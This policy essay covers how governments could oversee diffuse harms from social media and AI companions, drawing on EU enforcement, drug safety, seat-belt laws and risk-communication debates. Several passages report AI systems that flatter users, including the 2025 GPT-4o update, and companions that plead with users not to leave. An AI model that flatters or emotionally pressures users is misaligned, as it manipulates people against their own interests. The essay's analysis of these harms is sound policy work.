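Narrow rules could reduce the pressure for broader ones. Once a legislature has protected children from companion chatbots, its members can tell worried parents that they have dealt with AI. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told Mills's audience that he understood the idea of starting with children but thought AI was moving too fast for a gradual approach. He wants product liability rules and a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them.

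There are also reasons to expect some of this support to carry over to harms experienced as convenience. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred safety to innovation about equally strongly for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. This looks more like a general attitude to AI than a reaction to one kind of harm, although people clearly preferred governments to companies being in charge in policing and warfare, but not in the workplace. Quinnipiac's question about independent standards named no particular harm, and it drew more support than almost anything else pollsters have asked about AI.

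Some everyday harms are also alignment problems. An assistant that flatters its user, or an AI companion that begs its user to stay, does not do what the user would want on reflection. To enforce a rule against either, someone has to examine how the system behaves and how the company trained it. Inspectors who can do this for flattery would have some of the skills and access they need to look for more dangerous behaviour. Concern about children and AI companions therefore seems more likely to lead to alignment measures than concern about jobs or data centres, even though jobs did better in the message test.

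Some American states have passed laws on companion chatbots and others have not. This natural experiment may soon show how much support for such laws carries over to oversight of general-purpose AI. If the states with these laws require testing of general-purpose AI sooner than similar states without them, that will be some evidence for the strategy of starting with everyday harms. If they stop at age checks and reminders, that will suggest that voters and legislators see companion chatbots and general-purpose AI as separate problems.

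## How to oversee harms that users do not report

A regulator who waits for complaints will hear about an AI companion that begs its user to stay, but probably not about an assistant that slightly weakens its user's judgment, because no single user has the evidence to report that harm. Somebody has to look for it by comparing large groups of people.

### Comparisons that last long enough

When a platform changes its feed, it usually already tests the change on some users first and compares them with the rest for a few weeks, mostly on clicks and time spent. A regulator could require the platform to withhold a major new feature from a random group for a year or two, and to survey both groups about sleep, mood and loneliness.

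By the formula for one user's experiment, a company would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.06 SD, the size of Facebook's effect, and about 39,000 in each group to detect an effect of 0.02 SD. Even if only one in ten people answered the surveys, the company could detect the smaller effect by inviting fewer than 800,000 people, which is under 1% of users on a platform with 100 million.

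Such a comparison could have found Facebook's average effect on mood long before 2020. But it would miss any harm that spreads between people, because people in the group without the feature still have friends who use it. To detect that kind of harm, the company would have to randomise whole campuses or towns. People on the same campus resemble one another, so each adds less information. If 1% of the variation in mood lies between campuses and 1,000 students take part on each, the trial needs about 11 times as many people, or 48 campuses in each group. Facebook opened to colleges one after another and could have chosen the order at random, but randomising campuses is much harder once everyone has the product.

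The company would also have to publish what it found. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen show that a company can study its users and keep the results private, so a regulator would want the plan on record before the trial began. But publishing carries risks for a company. In 2014, Facebook researchers described an experiment that had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds for a week. The effects were tiny, but many people were furious that nobody had asked them, which gave other companies a reason to keep quiet about their experiments.

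Companies replace their AI models within months, so a two-year trial of one model might end after that model has been retired. A trial would be more useful if it varied a feature that outlasts any single model, such as memory or warmth, as the month-long British trial of warm and cold chatbots did.

### What medicine does after approval

Drug regulators assume that the trials before approval missed some side effects. They collect reports from doctors and patients and look for side effects that are reported unusually often with one drug. If 4% of the reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% for other drugs, they investigate.

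Relying on reports works well for rare and striking injuries and badly for common illnesses. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because of a trial with about 2,600 people. In the trial, 46 patients on the drug and 26 on a placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, and the difference appeared only after 18 months. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack would have had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Low mood and poor sleep are even more common, so reports alone would be nearly useless for detecting whether phones cause them.

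Regulators therefore also search health records for patterns that no doctor would see. Phones are harder to study this way, because medical records do not show which apps people use, and few non-users are left for comparison. AI companies can search their users' conversations. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations is the closest equivalent to drug safety monitoring that an AI assistant has had. But conversations do not show what happens to people afterwards, and searching them intrudes on users' privacy.

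Incident reporting is the weakest tool for overseeing diffuse harms. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Developers would not file such a report because a user became slightly lonelier over a year. A regulator could define some incidents statistically, for instance by requiring a report whenever the share of conversations with signs of dependence rises by 50%. But this would only work if companies also had to measure that share.

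### Europe's risk assessments

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to mental well-being, whether or not users complain. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These rules now cover 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

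A company can break this law by assessing its risks badly, even if nobody proves that it harmed a particular user. In July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law on the largest services, preliminarily found that Meta had done so. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it faults Meta for failing to consider features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and for disregarding information about minors' use at night. The investigators relied on Meta's internal documents, published research and interviews with experts. They want Meta to switch both features off by default and add effective screen-time breaks.

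The Commission objected to TikTok's addictive design in February. In November it also objected to TikTok's feed, because the feed can keep showing videos about sadness or body image to people who watch them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). All three cases concern adults as well as children, so they cover lost time, which American measures mostly ignore.

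None of these findings is final, and the Meta case took nearly 26 months to reach this stage. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta finding is contestable and that the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. Companies still have reason to take the law seriously, because the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. For TikTok's parent company, that would be about $11 billion if its 2025 turnover reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for.

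A limit on infinite scroll, like any rule about one feature, may also target the wrong feature, the company may find a substitute, or people may tap "next" instead. Before applying the limit to everyone, the Commission could have Meta switch off infinite scroll for a random half of users to test whether the limit works.

### Who gets to check

Outside researchers are supposed to check companies' claims about their own risks, but few have obtained the data they need. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the application portal opened, and were still assessing them. *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a team that applied on the opening day and learned in February that it had failed five of seven criteria,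 including proof that it could keep the data secure. Some strictness is reasonable with data this private, but *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that researchers need data to win funding and need funding to get through the application.

Platforms also reject requests for public data, which come under a separate provision. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), they argue that the proposed research is not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU. Even complete platform data would show only what people watched and for how long. To learn how they slept, researchers would have to link the data to surveys or health records.

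The same problem affects Meta's American settlement, which sets default time limits for teenagers. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to establish independently whether such measures work. X, then called Twitter, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later. (Boutopoulou works for a British taskforce on data access.)

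ChatGPT will have to comply with the DSA's strictest rules by January 2027, but the Commission has classed it as a search engine. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the obligations apply to its search function, which has 159.1 million users. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the designation covers retrieval but not conversation. Flattery and attachment come mostly from conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission starts supervising.

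### What AI developers test before release

Developers now measure sycophancy and, to some extent, dependence. When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, as it later admitted. By August it was publishing sycophancy scores for GPT-5, which did much better than GPT-4o. Anthropic reports on sycophancy in the documents it publishes with new Claude models.

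In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing models. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people.

These tests would probably have caught the GPT-4o update. They are less suited to slow harms such as dependence, because they grade the assistant's answers rather than changes in the people who use it. An assistant could pass every test and still replace the quick questions people used to ask their colleagues. The developer also chooses the test and decides what counts as passing. The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT came closer to what is needed because it followed people, but no rule requires a company to run such a trial before a release.

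### Laws that ran ahead of habit

American seat-belt laws are a precedent for acting on a danger before people change their behaviour or ask for a law. New cars had to have belts from 1968, but in the late 1970s only about 11% of drivers wore them. The National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* describes years of attempts to persuade the rest. Carmakers spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan and raised use by four or five percentage points.

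Marist Poll's *Time Machine* cites a 1985 study for carmakers in which 86% of Americans believed that seat belts saved lives but only 41% wore them, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. The 41% was probably self-reported, because MMWR, the bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control, puts use at 15% early that year and 23% at the end.

Compulsory seat belts had little support among the public or officials around 1980. A Michigan legislator who proposed a fine received hate mail comparing him to Hitler. New York nevertheless passed the first state law in 1984 after doctors campaigned for it. Most of the later pressure for such laws came from an organisation funded by carmakers, who would avoid a requirement to install automatic restraints, such as airbags, if belt laws covered two thirds of the population.

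| Law | Wore belts before | Wore belts after |
|---|---|---|
| Australian states, from 1970 | Just over 20% | About 75% |
| New York, from December 1984 | 16% | 57% in April 1985, 46% in September |
| 31 American states, 1984 to 1987 (national rate) | 14% | 42% |

The New York figures come from *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law* (Rood, Kraichy and Carubia, 1985), for which observers went to the same roads before and after the law. A rise of 41 points in six months is far too large to be due to chance or a gradual trend. The later drop shows that the law had not yet created a habit. Police enforcement and stricter laws raised national seat belt use over the following decades, and by 2025 it reached 91.3% among adults in front seats.

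The comparison with phones holds in one important way. Most trips end safely, so drivers learn little from experience about the value of a seat belt, just as phone owners learn little about a slight loss of sleep. In both cases, the lack of public demand for protection is poor evidence of the size of the danger.

But officials could count crash deaths. They estimated that the first eight state seat belt laws had saved 263 lives in 1985, and nobody can produce a comparable figure for a limit on infinite scroll. It was also clear how belts prevented deaths, and an observer at a traffic light could see who was wearing one. Fastening a belt takes a second and doesn't change the journey, whereas a limit on scrolling interrupts what people came to do.

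Some 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. This raised belt use to 60% or more in some models, but drivers hated it, and Congress repealed the requirement the same year. The most effective measure failed because people felt it on every trip. People might reject a phone that locks itself at midnight for the same reason, but they might accept a default that adults can change.

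### Whose judgment should count

With little public demand to guide them, officials would rely on experts. In *Misfearing* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that limits on human reasoning make people fear some small dangers and neglect some serious ones. His remedy, in the book *Laws of Fear*, is to give more authority to experts who are shielded from politics and weigh costs against benefits.

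Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object in *Fear of Democracy* that people's fears partly express their values, including their idea of a good society, so experts who correct for the fears also discard the values. Sunstein replies that culture influences beliefs about risk because people's reasoning is limited. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answer in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that anyone committed to democracy must not dismiss popular views for that reason.

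The argument was mostly about excessive fear, but it also applies to lack of concern. Adults who are unconcerned about their screen time may be underestimating a harm, or they may think that how they spend an evening is nobody else's business. An expert who treats their lack of concern as a mistake has already rejected the second explanation.

Experts also make value judgments when they choose what to measure. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic notes that accidental deaths in American coal mines between 1950 and 1970 fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. A government that needs coal might prefer the first measure and a union leader the second. Similarly, TikTok benefits the average user if we measure how much money students want for quitting on their own, but does harm if we measure how much they would pay for everyone to quit. Cost-benefit analysis cannot settle which figure to use.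 Slovic concludes that whoever defines risk controls the solution, and he wants citizens to help define risk.

This is a good reason to let the public help decide which harms count, but not to ask people how large those harms are. Members of a citizens' panel could sensibly debate whether an hour of lost sleep matters more than an hour of amusement, but they could not work out from their own lives how many hours of sleep people lose.

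Others object that the state should leave adults alone when they knowingly choose a product. This is a strong argument against bans and compulsory time limits. It is a much weaker argument against measuring harm, because people can hardly choose knowingly if the company has found a harm and kept it private, or has never looked. The objection also does not settle how to handle harm to people who stay off a platform, since they did not choose it.

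### Making people care

Peter Sandman, an adviser on risk communication, proposed a way to create the missing demand. *Risk Communication* (Sandman, 1987) defines risk as the sum of "hazard", the death rate, and "outrage", everything else that upsets people about a risk. For example, one hazard may kill 50 anonymous people a year across the country, while another may have a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. Both have the same expected toll, but only the threat to the neighbourhood causes an outcry. Sandman advises making serious hazards more outrageous and modest ones less so, and he cites campaigns against drunk driving as a success.

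The advice assumes that someone already knows which hazards are serious. Campaigners against drunk driving had death counts, but people who warn about AI dependence have a few trials with small or conflicting results. If they stir up outrage before they know whether the hazard is serious, they may not be able to calm it later. In Britain, a 1998 study of 12 children set off a scare that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism. Vaccination fell from about 92% of young children to 80% within a few years, although much larger studies found no link.

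Campaigners would have a stronger case if they directed outrage at conduct they can prove. A company that hides its research, or lets its companion chatbot send pleading messages to people who have said goodbye, has done something objectionable whatever the chatbot's average effect on loneliness.

### Loosening a product market trap

Bursztyn and colleagues compare several ways to help people who use a platform mainly because others do, and they favour rules about design. A company can attract users by making life worse for those who stay away. Their examples are TikTok hiding comments and X hiding full threads from people without accounts. Regulators could restrict such features or require quieter default notification settings.

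| Option | How it might help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Design rules | Staying away costs less | Hard to identify which parts of an algorithm exploit the fear of missing out |
| Tax on use | Fewer users, so less pressure on others to join | Hurts people who value the platform; companies might absorb or hide it |
| Broad restrictions | Everyone leaves together | Takes the platform from those who are glad of it |
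| Voluntary group breaks | Friends leave together by choice | Few people may join |

Their experiment tested none of these options. It measured what students would pay to be rid of a platform, not how much they would benefit from fewer notifications. Design rules can also weaken other policies. If people could see everything on TikTok without an account, students would find it easier not to have one, but an age limit that only restricts accounts, like Australia's, would achieve even less.

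Bursztyn and colleagues think some tax would probably improve students' well-being overall, but a small one might not change much. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave for four weeks, so a $5 tax would lead few people to quit. An hourly tax might cut use more. In the screen-time experiment, paying participants $2.50 for each hour they cut reduced their use by 39%, but a tax at that rate would cost the average participant about $120 a month on their remaining use.

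Bursztyn and colleagues see a stronger case for broad restrictions on children than on adults. Older adults may worry less about missing out and use the platforms more for information, and even on campus many students wanted to keep TikTok. For adults, they prefer design rules, warning labels or perhaps moderate taxes, much as governments treat alcohol and cigarettes. A label would help least the students in their experiment who already wished the platform did not exist and stayed because their friends were on it.
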